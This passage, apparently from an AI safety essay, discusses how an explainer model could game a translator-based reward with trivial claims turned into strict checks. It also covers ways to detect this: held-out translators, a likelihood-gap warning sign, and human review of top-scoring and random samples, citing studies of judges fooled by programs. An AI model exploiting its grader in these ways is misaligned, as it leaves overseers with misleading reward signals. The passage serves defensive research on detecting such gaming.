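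A translator that writes overly strict checks can also make a trivial claim look informative. If it tested "returns a list" by requiring `top_k([4, 9, 1, 7], 2)` to equal `[9, 7]`, the check would reject two of the six mutants. An explainer could then earn reward by making trivial claims that the translator tends to turn into stricter checks.

### Translators kept out of training and human review

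Developers can detect some of these problems by testing the same explanations with translators that never contribute to the reward. Adapting Mahmoud and colleagues' measure, they could regularly take the claims that newly pass the training translator's checks and calculate what share fail the other translators' checks. If that share keeps rising, the explainer is probably learning to exploit the training translator. If developers repeatedly use the other translators to decide which version of the explainer to keep, it may start to exploit their mistakes too.

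Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no other judges. They had the model write answers with the grading criteria in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the criteria. This gap narrowed as the true quality of the answers improved, with a correlation of at least 0.91 in every run. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing around when true quality peaked, while the training reward kept rising. Nobody has tried this with an explainer, where a coverage list would have to replace the criteria.

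People should review some of the highest-scoring explanations, because selecting for a high score also selects for the checker's mistakes. M and Karmakar had Claude models judge Python programs without running them. When they chose the most overrated of 32 ordinary programs for each problem, the judge's score exceeded the true score by 0.53 on average. Programs that a model had written to fool the judge scored 0.21 below their true score, partly because most of them worked.

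Reviewers also need a random sample. In M and Karmakar's small artificial tests, the judge improved more from labels on 150 programs it had picked than from labels on 1,500 random ones. With real Python programs, labelling randomly chosen ones worked better. A random sample also shows how common each habit is, whereas a sample of high-scoring explanations mainly shows which habits earn the most reward.
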